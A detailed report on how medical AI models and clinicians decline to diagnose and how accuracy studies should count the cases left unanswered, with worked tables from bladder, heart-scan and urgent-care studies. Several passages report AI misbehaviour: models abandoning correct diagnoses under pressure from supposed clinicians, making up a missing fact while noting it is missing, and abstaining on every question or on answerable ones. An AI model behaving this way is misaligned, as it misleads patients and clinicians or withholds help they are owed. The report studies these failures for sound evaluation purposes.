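These results are worrying, but deleting the answer is an odd way to create uncertainty, because the case description is still complete. A model that can diagnose the case should confidently reject every option, so the test measures whether a model checks the options against its own diagnosis more than whether it can detect uncertainty. Doctors who have sat many exams might also pick the closest option, because test-takers learn to expect a right answer on the list.

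One direct comparison with doctors used a different format, the script concordance test, in which participants form a hypothesis about a patient and then reconsider it in light of new information. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek often scored below senior residents, and that the researchers blamed overconfidence. This suggests that doctors may be better at adjusting their confidence, though it doesn't show how often they would decline to diagnose.

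### Offering "I don't know"

Guo and colleagues also tested two extra choices together. They told models to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every option, and "I don't know" if they were too unsure to make a diagnosis. A model that used these choices well would replace some of its less certain answers with "I don't know" and give fewer wrong answers, or at least no more.

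On the *JAMA* cases, only four of the 17 models did this. The others rarely chose the new "I don't know" option, but adding it still changed their other answers. Some chose "None of the above" more often and made fewer mistakes, which is safer but hard to explain. Others, including GPT-5.2, chose wrong answers more often. Across all 17 models, 5% of answers on these cases were "I don't know" and 71% were wrong options.

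The four-of-17 result shows that the models behaved erratically, but some of the changes were small. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on the licensing questions. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its wrong answers fell on the *JAMA* cases and rose on the licensing questions.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) made questions uncertain in a more realistic way, by using an AI to remove the most informative clue from each one while leaving the right answer on the list. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of them, all small or old by current standards. Reviewers checked a sample of 49 edited questions given to Alibaba's Qwen models and judged that a clinician would have abstained on 38. The models abstained on only five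 of those 38, and on two others where abstaining was unnecessary.

So the Qwen models were usually right when they abstained, but they failed to abstain in 87% of the cases that called for it. They had been told that one option was correct and to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", which may partly explain why they abstained so rarely. A person given those instructions might not abstain much either.

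Adding an abstain option also raised the models' measured uncertainty more than removing the vital clue did. Losing the clue should raise a doctor's uncertainty more, because only the missing clue is a medical reason for doubt.

Even a model that can abstain may choose a wrong answer under pressure. After the models in the *ROUNDS* study made a diagnosis, Fang and colleagues told them that experienced clinicians favoured a different, incorrect one. The models could keep their answer, change it or abstain. GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses, replacing 116 with wrong ones and abstaining on 43. Most of the wrong replacements were the disease the clinicians supposedly favoured. This is a particular problem for an AI that gives second opinions.

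### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also reward abstention during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave two very small models 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average if it answers, so it should answer only when this is more than the reward for abstaining. If that reward is 0.3, the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 65%.

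The table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Option added, no training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained with a reward of 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Training reduced wrong answers by about 22 percentage points, but it also reduced right answers by nearly 20. The model was right in 82% of the cases it still answered. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens to the patients in the 41% of cases it declined. It probably is if a specialist sees them the next day, but if nobody does, many of them have lost a correct diagnosis.

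A reward that works for one model can fail for another. The second model, Granite, had 2 billion parameters and got fewer than half of the questions right before training, so it lost points on average by answering. With the same reward of 0.3, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so all of these percentages are rough.

### Asking for more information

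For many patients, the best response from a model is a question. Asking the woman with chest pain whether it hurts more when she breathes in is useful, even though it means declining to diagnose her for now.

Handler and colleagues tested this with conversations from HealthBench, which includes marking criteria written by physicians. In 181 conversations, the patient had left out important details but mentioned nothing alarming. The five models answered without asking for those details in 73% to 96% of these conversations. In another 180, details were also missing but the problem might have been urgent, and the models failed to recommend urgent care in 5% to 36%. The models seem to react to signs of danger much more reliably than to missing details.

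The first measure is fairly strict. When one patient described repeated hand tremors, Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave some advice and recommended seeing a doctor, but it earned 8% of the available marks. Many patients would find that answer reasonable, although it would have been better to ask when the tremors happen and what medicines the patient takes. The main grader, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models tested and had the lowest overall failure rate on these conversations. A second grader, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with its grades.

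A model may notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) gave small Qwen models problems with a missing fact, such as working out the cost of a phone call without the starting rate. Qwen3-4B often wrote in its reasoning that the rate was missing, but in more than 40% of those cases it then made one up and gave an exact price. Adding two sentences to the instructions, telling the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't, raised correct abstention from 47% to 75% and barely changed accuracy on solvable problems. These were mostly maths problems, but the results suggest that some models abstain too little because of how developers train them to respond, not because they can't detect missing information. Developers usually reward models for reaching a final answer.

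A study that does not permit a model to ask questions or abstain may therefore understate what the model can do. It may also understate what doctors can do, since they would normally ask without needing permission.

### Abstention caused by the prompt

Models can also abstain when they shouldn't. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three small, fast models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on logic questions whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

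The researchers then took the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and removed that option. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they were evidently better able to answer these questions than their abstentions suggested. Offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had almost the same effect, and one model's response described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

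Ling and colleagues treat this as a bias rather than an inability, but 66% is not very good when there are only two choices. A model could score 66% by answering about a third of the questions correctly without guessing and guessing on the rest. The models had also scored about 79% on the full set of questions before "Unknown" was added, so they tended to abstain on the harder ones. By this rough estimate, about a third of the abstentions were on questions the models could answer without guessing, and the others were reasonable.

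The problem almost disappeared on medical questions. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to four-option licensing questions, the three models chose it only 0.6% to 2.5% of the time. This fits the other medical experiments, in which models abstained too little.

Removing the option to decline and asking again would be useful in any comparison with clinicians. If an AI gets 90% of its declined cases right when forced to answer, it is abstaining on the wrong cases, whereas at 30% the abstentions are probably protecting patients. Researchers could check the doctors' abstentions in the same way.

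### Measuring confidence without an abstain option

Because the wording of an option to decline has so much influence, researchers often leave the option out. They let the model give a diagnosis, measure its confidence, and treat answers below a confidence threshold as abstentions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) illustrates three ways to do this, using the example of a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever whom the model diagnosed with appendicitis.

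| Signal | How researchers obtain it | Confidence in appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Average the probabilities the model gave to each piece of the word | 76% |
| Agreement | Ask 15 times and count the most common answer | 67% (10 of 15) |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | 60% |

With a threshold of 70%, the model would answer according to the first signal and abstain according to the other two.

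Language models write words in fragments, so averaging the fragments' output probabilities can overstate the probability of a diagnosis. This model gave "append" a probability of 32%, "icit" 97% and "is" almost 100%, for an average of 76%. But the last two fragments are nearly certain once the model has written "append", so their probabilities add little information about the diagnosis. The probability of the whole word is the product of the three numbers, which is only 31%.

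Researchers can't always get these probabilities. Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study because the company doesn't release probabilities for them. According to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), output probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot.

Agreement works with any model but requires several runs per patient, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Of the five answers that weren't appendicitis, three were "acute gastroenteritis" and two were "viral gastroenteritis", which may or may not be a real disagreement. A model can also give the same wrong diagnosis 15 times.

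Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, and researchers can ask doctors for it too. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

### Calibration

A confidence signal is well calibrated if its percentages match how often the answers are right. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. If 90 diagnoses in the first group and 60 in the second are correct, its calibration is perfect. If only 80 and 50 are correct, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points in both groups. Researchers often report the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, as the expected calibration error, which is 0.10 in the second example.

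Good calibration is not enough for choosing when to abstain. A model that is right about 150 of 200 patients and reports 75% confidence for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which 50 are wrong. The model also needs to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect.

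The best recent evidence on stated confidence comes from MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, including some with no correct option listed and some that nobody could answer. Griot and colleagues used it in 2025 to argue that language models are not aware enough of their own limits for medicine. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model.

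| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Recognised that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1-nano's confidence was almost useless for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5.5's was much better, which weakens the claim that language models in general can't separate the two. But GPT-5.5 still failed to recognize about a third of the cases where the correct answer was missing and nearly half of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong. If it abstained when it was least confident, it would avoid many of its errors but still make some of the most confident ones.

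There is less evidence about the other signals in models this strong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and output probability on the same questions, but it used GPT-4.1-mini and only 50 questions from each test, none of them specifically medical. On difficult science questions, agreement tracked correctness slightly better than the other two, while stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to drop. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. None of the signals was reliable enough to use alone.

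A model's stated confidence also tends to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that takes a model's most common answer over several runs and averages the confidence it stated each time. Its calibration error was 17.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of general question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training lowered these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 but didn't close the gap.

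In an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London described a similar problem with medical cases, in which models give the same confidence score to a patient unlike any in their training as to a textbook case. A single overall calibration figure can hide this. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) found that the reliability of confidence signals varies with medical specialty and question type. A hospital that wants to use a model for skin disease would therefore need to check that its confidence scores are reliable for skin disease.

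### Sets of diagnoses

Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to produce a set of diagnoses rather than one diagnosis with a confidence score. The set is built to contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Unlike an ordinary differential, it grows when the model is less sure.

To build the sets, researchers first run the model on patients whose diagnoses they already know, and record the probability it gives each patient's true diagnosis. Suppose that probability is at least 15% for nine out of ten patients. The set for each new patient then includes every diagnosis the model gives at least 15%. If the model gives the woman with chest pain a 55% chance of a heart attack, 30% of muscle strain, 10% of a lung clot and 5% of acid reflux, her set contains the heart attack and the muscle strain. Under a simple rule, the model would answer when the set has one diagnosis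 and abstain when it has more.

The method can also leave out a deadly disease. In the example, it omits the lung clot, though no doctor would ignore a 10% chance of one. This happens because the method is designed to include the true diagnosis in 90% of cases, regardless of which diseases can kill.

The 90% is also an average over all patients, and it holds only if the new patients resemble the earlier ones. A threshold set in a specialist hospital could fail in a family doctor's practice.

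*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports tests of a Qwen model and Jais, a model built for Arabic, on multiple-choice questions. The models' prediction sets included the right answer almost exactly as often as intended. But to include it 90% of the time, Qwen's sets had to contain 63% of the options on average in English and 78% in Arabic. Jais's sets had to contain 86% and 89%, hardly better than picking options at random, which would require 90% of the options.

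A doctor would be most tempted to act on the sets with a single answer, but these were right less often than the overall rate of 90%. Qwen produced a single answer for 23% of the English questions, and 86.7% of those answers were right. In Arabic, 78.1% of the single answers were right. The overall rate still reached 90% because many other sets included every option and so could not be wrong.

Even so, a large set can be a useful warning. Machcha and colleagues found that most of their models were less accurate when the set was larger, though GPT-4.1 was an exception in some tests.

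Open-ended diagnosis is harder because there is no fixed list of options to choose from. Researchers can ask the model many times and build the set from its answers, but the set can't contain a disease that is missing from those answers. If the right diagnosis is among the answers for only 85% of patients, no set built from them can include it for 90%. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls this limit a ceiling and proposes predicting, before building the set, whether the model's answers are likely to include the right one. That prediction may be the only warning that a patient's disease is missing from the answers.

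## Counting the cases left unanswered

When a doctor or an AI declines some cases, researchers can leave those cases out of the score, count them as wrong, or count them according to what the clinic will do with the patients. In one study of a cancer scan, this choice alone changes specificity from almost 100% to 83%.

### A table with a third row

The earlier table of 1,000 chest pain patients had no row for inconclusive results. In 1987, Simel and colleagues proposed a layout with a third row for them. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, illustrate it with a bladder cancer study by Blick and colleagues, which tested a type of CT scan of the urinary tract in patients who had come to a hospital clinic because of blood in their urine.

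| Scan result | Bladder cancer | No bladder cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 | 131 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 | 111 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 | 505 |
| Total | 148 | 599 | 747 |

The scan was inconclusive for 111 patients, or 15%. About 20% of all the patients had bladder cancer, compared with 9% of those with an inconclusive scan and 1.6% of those with a negative one. An inconclusive scan therefore made cancer less likely, but the risk was still too high to send the patient home.

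Shinkins and colleagues would use the third row only for tests that worked properly but gave an unclear result. Repeating such a test will probably give another unclear result. They would list failed and missing tests separately, along with the causes, because a simple repeat may solve the problem. In the bladder study, five scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer. Blick's team left them out but reported them.

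By the same logic, a model's low-confidence abstention belongs in the third row and an unreadable photograph belongs in the separate list. But a failed test can be a clue to the patient's condition. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which doctors' ability to interpret the image was related to how much calcium had built up on the patient's heart valve. Before setting failed tests aside, researchers should therefore check whether failures are more common in people with the disease.

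### Five ways to score the inconclusive scans

The table below applies five scoring rules to the same 747 patients.

| How researchers count the 111 scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Question the figures answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 94.2% | 99.8% | How accurate is the scan when its result is clear? |
| All positive | 94.6% | 83.0% | What if every patient with an unclear scan has a further examination? |
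| All negative | 87.8% | 99.8% | What if all of these patients go home? |
| All wrong (worst case) | 87.8% | 83.0% | How often does the scan alone give the right answer? |
| All right (best case) | 94.6% | 99.8% | How good could the results be if later tests sorted these patients perfectly? |

Shinkins and colleagues call leaving unclear results out "unfortunately common" and think it is rarely justified. Here it makes the scan look nearly perfect. It also lets an AI score 100% by answering one easy case correctly and declining all the others. Researchers who leave cases out should at least report the coverage, which is 85% for this scan. They can also report the share of all patients who got a correct answer, which is 84%, compared with 99% among patients with a clear result. But readers may overlook these less familiar figures, and reviews that pool studies usually use only sensitivity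 and specificity.

Counting unclear results as positive makes sense if those patients will have the same examination as patients who test positive. Blick's team considered using the scan instead of a flexible-camera examination of the bladder. Missing a cancer is so serious that patients with an unclear scan would still have needed an examination with a rigid camera. The 101 people with unclear scans but no cancer therefore count as false alarms, because they would have had a procedure they didn't need. Counting them this way lowers the scan's positive predictive value from 99% to 58%.

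The same rule suits an AI that defers to a clinician, as long as a clinician then examines the patient. Even then, sensitivity measures only the share of patients with the disease who will be examined, and the clinician may still miss the disease. An AI that deferred every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so neither figure means much without the other.

Counting every unclear result as wrong treats an abstention like a false answer. But a patient whose scan was unclear can have another test, while one wrongly told that they don't have cancer may not come back for months. This worst-case count is useful as a lower limit on how often the scan gave the right answer, but it exaggerates the harm of unclear results.

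To reach the best case, a clinic would need a follow-up test that was never wrong. The "all positive" and "all negative" figures are more practical, because a clinic could treat the 111 patients' unclear results as all positive or all negative.

### When it is fair to leave cases out

The best evidence across many studies on how much the scoring rule matters comes from CT coronary angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed arteries in the heart. Calcium in the artery walls can make parts of the scan unreadable. The dissertation *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013) presents a review of these scans that Schütz (spelled Schuetz in English), Schlattmann and Dewey published in the *BMJ* in 2012. They found 120 eligible studies, which handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail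 to calculate accuracy with both a two-row and a three-row table.

Across those 26 studies, the pooled sensitivity was 98.2% with the two-row table, but 92.7% when the researchers used the three-row table and counted every unreadable scan as wrong. The share of people with narrowed arteries whom the scan missed therefore rose about fourfold, from 1.8% to 7.3%. Schütz and the other researchers call this the "intention to diagnose" approach and argue that it gives a more realistic picture of how a test performs in practice. A later review, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, used the same worst-case rule.

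Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that leaving out unreadable scans can be fair if the failures are random among people with the disease and also random among people without it. Suppose a scan detects a disease in 90% of people who have it. If 100 people with the disease are scanned and a power cut ruins ten of the scans at random, the scan should detect the disease in about 81 of the other 90 people, which is still 90%. Counting the ten ruined scans as missed cases would lower the measured sensitivity to about 81%, even though the scan is no worse at detecting the disease.

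Ma, Suri and Chu confirmed this with simulated studies. When 10% of results were missing at random, leaving them out gave almost exactly the true sensitivity and specificity. Counting them as wrong made both about 12% lower than their true values. Leaving results out could still distort the predictive values if tests failed more often in people without the disease, because the disease would then be more common among the remaining patients than in the original group.

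They also recalculated the results of the 26 heart scan studies under several rules.

| How the researchers counted unreadable heart scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| All positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| All negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| All wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. Leaving out random failures gives a good estimate of how accurate the scan would be if every image were readable. The worst-case estimate is closer to what a doctor can expect when sending a patient for a scan, since some patients will come back without an answer, whatever the reason.

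When a model abstains because its confidence is low, the missing answers are supposed to be the ones most likely to be wrong, so they are not a random sample. Suppose 100 people have a disease and a model would detect it in 86 of them if forced to answer every case. It abstains on the 20 cases where it is least confident, and would have got only ten of those right. It detects the disease in 76 of the other 80 people, or 95%. Counting the 20 abstentions as wrong gives 76%. Neither figure is close to the 86% it would have scored with forced answers. The 95% correctly describes the cases the model answered, but we should not expect the same accuracy for all 100.

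### Removing cases can also change the clinicians' score

If researchers remove the cases that an AI declined to answer, they also remove the clinicians' answers to those cases, so the AI's abstentions determine which patients both sides are scored on. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that leaving out indeterminate results can limit a study to patients at the extremes, which is a form of spectrum bias.

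The effect on the ranking depends on how well the clinicians did with the patients who were removed. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 cases and gets 64 right (80%), while clinicians get 60 of the same 80 right (75%), so the AI leads by five percentage points. If the other 20 patients are just as hard for the clinicians, removing them may not make much difference. But perhaps the AI declined them because it couldn't examine a rash that any doctor would recognise, and the clinicians got 18 of them right. The clinicians then score 78% over all 100 patients, and the AI would have to get 14 of its 20 declined cases right to match that.

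If researchers keep the clinicians' answers to the cases the AI declined, they can easily test for this by reporting the clinicians' score on those cases separately from their score on the cases the AI answered.

### What regulators and guidelines recommend

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies that want to sell a diagnostic test in the United States not to drop unclear results. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is not binding, warns that doing so will probably bias the estimates of accuracy. One alternative it suggests is to calculate accuracy twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. For the bladder scan, that would mean reporting a sensitivity of 94.6% with a specificity of 83.0%, and then 87.8% with 99.8%.

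The FDA adds that this may not be reasonable for every test and tells companies to consult its statisticians. It also recommends reporting how many people the researchers planned to test, how many they tested, analysed and left out, and how many of the unclear results came from people with and without the disease. Those last two numbers are the third row of the table, and anyone can use them to recalculate the accuracy under a different rule.

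Academic researchers have a similar guideline in STARD, whose 2015 version requires them to report how they handled indeterminate results. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results* explains this requirement, noting that some tests have been indeterminate in up to 40% of cases and that how often this happens helps indicate how useful a test will be. It describes several ways to handle these results, including assuming the worst or best case, but doesn't require any particular one. A study can therefore follow STARD and still leave out every case the AI declined, as long as the researchers report the omission.

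Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, a version of STARD for AI studies, in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, STARD-AI's extra items on AI make the checklist longer, which may discourage researchers from using it. The review also says that STARD-AI lacks detailed instructions for authors and will improve studies only if researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

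Experience with the original STARD guideline suggests that this concern is real. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews of whether studies followed the guideline and found that only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) had properly reported their inconclusive and missing results. The share ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers interpreted the requirement differently. The reviews were published between 2005 and 2011, so they are weak evidence about current AI studies, but they show that publishing a guideline doesn't ensure that researchers follow it.

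In *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output*, Biswas, writing from the FDA, considers a three-row table better than ignoring intermediate results, but of limited use if the extra information doesn't help clinicians make better decisions about their patients. Reports of AI studies should therefore state what a clinic is supposed to do with patients who get intermediate results, which would also settle how to score those cases.

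### Symptom apps and the IDx-DR trial

Some older studies of medical software reported unanswered cases. Gilbert and colleagues (2020) compared symptom apps with general practitioners and scored each app both with and without the vignettes it left unanswered.

Suppose one app answers 100 of 200 vignettes and gets 80 right, while another answers all 200 and gets 120 right. The first app leads by 80% to 60% if unanswered vignettes are excluded, but trails by 40% to 60% if they count as wrong. Accuracy on answered vignettes helps a user decide whether to trust an answer on the screen. Someone choosing an app for a large group of patients also needs the score that counts unanswered vignettes as wrong, because the first app might give half the patients no answer.

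The 2018 trial of IDx-DR, the eye-screening AI, compared it with a reference standard instead of with clinicians. As described earlier, Abràmoff and colleagues left out the 33 patients with rejected photographs, ten of whom had the disease. They separately reported that 96.1% of patients had usable photographs. The AI's sensitivity was 87.2%, above the preset goal of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, above the preset goal of 82.5%.

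Putting the 33 patients back gives approximately the following results.

| How to count the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| All positive | About 88% | About 87.5% |
| All wrong | About 83% | About 87.5% |

The AI would have met both goals if unreadable photographs had counted as positive, but missed the sensitivity goal if they had counted as wrong. With such a small group, the difference is only about four percentage points. The trial's estimate of sensitivity was already less certain than that, with a plausible range of 81.8% to 91.2%.

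Counting these patients as positive seems fairest if the clinic sends everyone with unreadable photographs to an eye specialist. The AI is meant to identify who needs to see a specialist, and these patients still get an examination. If the clinic sends them home instead, it misses the ten who have the disease, and 83% is the more accurate figure. The people who operated the AI in the trial had standardized training, so unreadable photographs may be more common in routine use.

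### The visits in which an AI withheld its advice

The scoring rule matters much more in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), where the AI withheld its advice in about a fifth of the visits with complete records. The study covered 461 video visits at Cedars-Sinai Connect, an online clinic for urgent but mostly minor problems. Other physicians later rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of these visits, compared with 67.1% for the treating physicians' decisions.

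The study has advantages over tests with vignettes because its patients were real and described their own symptoms. Each patient typed a complaint into an app, and an AI built by the company K Health asked about 25 questions over five minutes. The AI combined the answers with the patient's medical record, then suggested a diagnosis along with any prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient then saw a physician by video. The ratings covered the whole plan, so ordering a test or sending the patient to another doctor could earn full marks.

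The raters used four grades: optimal, reasonable, inadequate and potentially harmful. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection was inadequate, and failing to send a patient whose case seemed urgent to an emergency department was potentially harmful. The raters gave the AI the better grade in 20.8% of visits, the physician the better grade in 11.3%, and both the same grade in the remaining 67.9%. The AI's advice was potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 4.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

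The AI could also abstain. It estimated the chance that a patient needed an emergency department, and if that chance was neither clearly high nor clearly low, it withheld its diagnosis and suggested only that the physician consider an emergency referral. Every patient saw a physician anyway, so when the AI abstained, it was deferring to the physician.

Zeltzer and colleagues began with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 in which patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. They chose these symptoms in advance because earlier research had found the AI accurate on them, so the selection favoured the AI. They excluded 94 visits with incomplete records, which left 639. They then removed the 133 visits in which the AI had withheld its recommendations and 45 in which the patient had seen a clinician who wasn't a physician.

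The 77.1% and 67.1% therefore apply only to visits in which the AI gave advice. Zeltzer and colleagues state this clearly and show the number of excluded visits in a diagram. Cedars-Sinai's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025), mentions the 461 visits but not the 133. It also quotes K Health co-founder Ran Shaul as saying that the study tested the AI "in real-world conditions, not contrived scenarios". This is true of the visits in the study, but real-world conditions also include the patients on whom the AI abstained.

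### What the missing visits could change

The possible effect of the missing visits can only be estimated roughly, because the paper doesn't report how many of the 133 patients saw a physician. In the visits with AI recommendations, 461 of 506 patients (91%) did. If the same share applies to the 133, about 121 of them saw a physician, for a total of about 582 physician visits. The table's figures for all 582 visits are this report's calculations, not results from the paper.

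| | The 461 visits in the study | All 582, if none of the extra 121 were optimal | All 582, if all of the extra 121 were optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 77.1% | About 61% | About 82% |
| Physicians | 67.1% | About 53% | About 74% |

The AI's recommendations were optimal in about 355 of the 582 visits (61%). The physicians' decisions were optimal in about 310 of the 461 visits in which they were rated. Nobody rated their decisions in the other 121, so their share over all 582 visits could be anywhere from 53% to 74%. If the AI gets no credit for visits in which it withheld advice, the physicians would match it by making the optimal decision in about 46 of the 121 unrated visits (38%).

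Over all the visits, the AI may have done better than the physicians, worse or about the same. A withheld recommendation is not an error, because the AI was designed to leave these patients to the physician's judgement, and a physician did see them. The raters might also have considered "think about an emergency referral" the best advice for some of these patients, so the AI's figure could also be higher than 61%.

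The ratings in the paper are only weak evidence of which is most likely. The 121 patients were probably harder than average for the physicians too, because it was unclear how urgent their problems were. The main decision was whether to send them for emergency care, and both sides made referral mistakes in the visits the raters examined. Zeltzer and colleagues examined why the grades differed in 111 visits where at least one side's plan was inadequate or worse. In 15.2% of these, the AI did better because the physician had failed to refer the patient for in-person care. The physician did better in 8.0% because the AI had recommended a needless emergency visit, and in another 5.9% because the AI had missed a referral. These figures are too close to predict who would have done better with the missing patients.

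### Other reasons for caution about the result

The physicians could scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. The study therefore didn't compare the AI with physicians working alone. The AI's lead over unaided physicians would have been larger than ten points if some physicians followed good advice from it, and smaller if the advice misled some of them.

The raters also knew which plan came from the AI, because its structured recommendations looked different from the physicians' notes. This could have biased them in either direction. They needed a third opinion in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician disagreed, so the grades were partly a matter of judgement. The study had no data on what happened to the patients afterwards, which might have shown whose plan was better.

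K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study. Eight of the 11 authors worked for the company, and its employees helped extract the data and carry out the ratings. Two of the other authors worked at Cedars-Sinai, which runs the online clinic as a joint venture with K Health. The authors from Cedars-Sinai and Tel Aviv University led the interpretation and writing, and according to the paper, K Health did not influence the conclusions. These ties don't mean the result is wrong, but ratings by people who know which plan is the AI's are easier to influence than a blood test or a biopsy.

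Reducing the uncertainty about the missing visits would have taken fairly little work. The physicians had already treated these patients, so the researchers could have asked the raters to grade those decisions as well, which would have narrowed the physicians' range of 53% to 74% to a single figure. At about 20 minutes per visit for each of two raters, grading the 121 visits would have taken roughly 80 hours.

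## Comparing accuracy at the same share of cases answered

Selective accuracy usually rises when an AI or a doctor declines more cases, even if neither gets better at diagnosis. To compare them fairly, researchers need to measure their accuracy at the same coverage.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and 400 are hard. A doctor gets 97% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right, and an AI gets 95% and 60%. If the doctor has to answer every case and the AI answers only the easy ones, the AI's accuracy is 95% and the doctor's is 86%, even though the doctor is more accurate on both groups.

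*Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT* compared a model with human readers at estimating age from collarbone scans. Nine in ten of the human estimates were within 3.29 years of the true age. The model did better only after the researchers dropped more than 14.7% of the cases, those it was least certain about. The human figure covered every case, although the researchers describe it as an optimistic estimate.

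Giving both sides the same confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested two models, Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, on medical questions. Jev was rarely at least 90% confident, so it looks safer if you count only the errors made at that level (48, compared with 180 for GPT-6 Sol). On one set of questions, Jev reached 90% confidence in 17.3% of cases and got 75.9% of those right, while GPT-6 Sol reached it in 71.1% and got 91.1% of those right.

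### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and colleagues, who described it in 2010.

To draw a risk-coverage curve, researchers have the model answer every case and record its confidence in each answer. They sort the answers by confidence and set a threshold that keeps only the most confident one, then lower it until every answer is kept. At each step, they plot the error rate among the kept answers against coverage, the share of cases those answers represent.

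Suppose a model answers ten cases, and its fifth and sixth most confident answers are wrong. Its error rate is zero up to a coverage of 40%. It rises to 20% at 50% coverage and 33% at 60%, then falls back to 20% when the model answers all ten.

The right-hand end of the curve is the error rate when the model must answer every case, and most comparisons report only that point. If the confidence scores are useful, the curve is lower on the left, where the model answers only the cases it is most confident about; otherwise it is roughly flat, and declining cases doesn't reduce the error rate. The curves for an AI and a group of clinicians can also cross, and then which side looks better depends on the coverage.

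### The area under the curve

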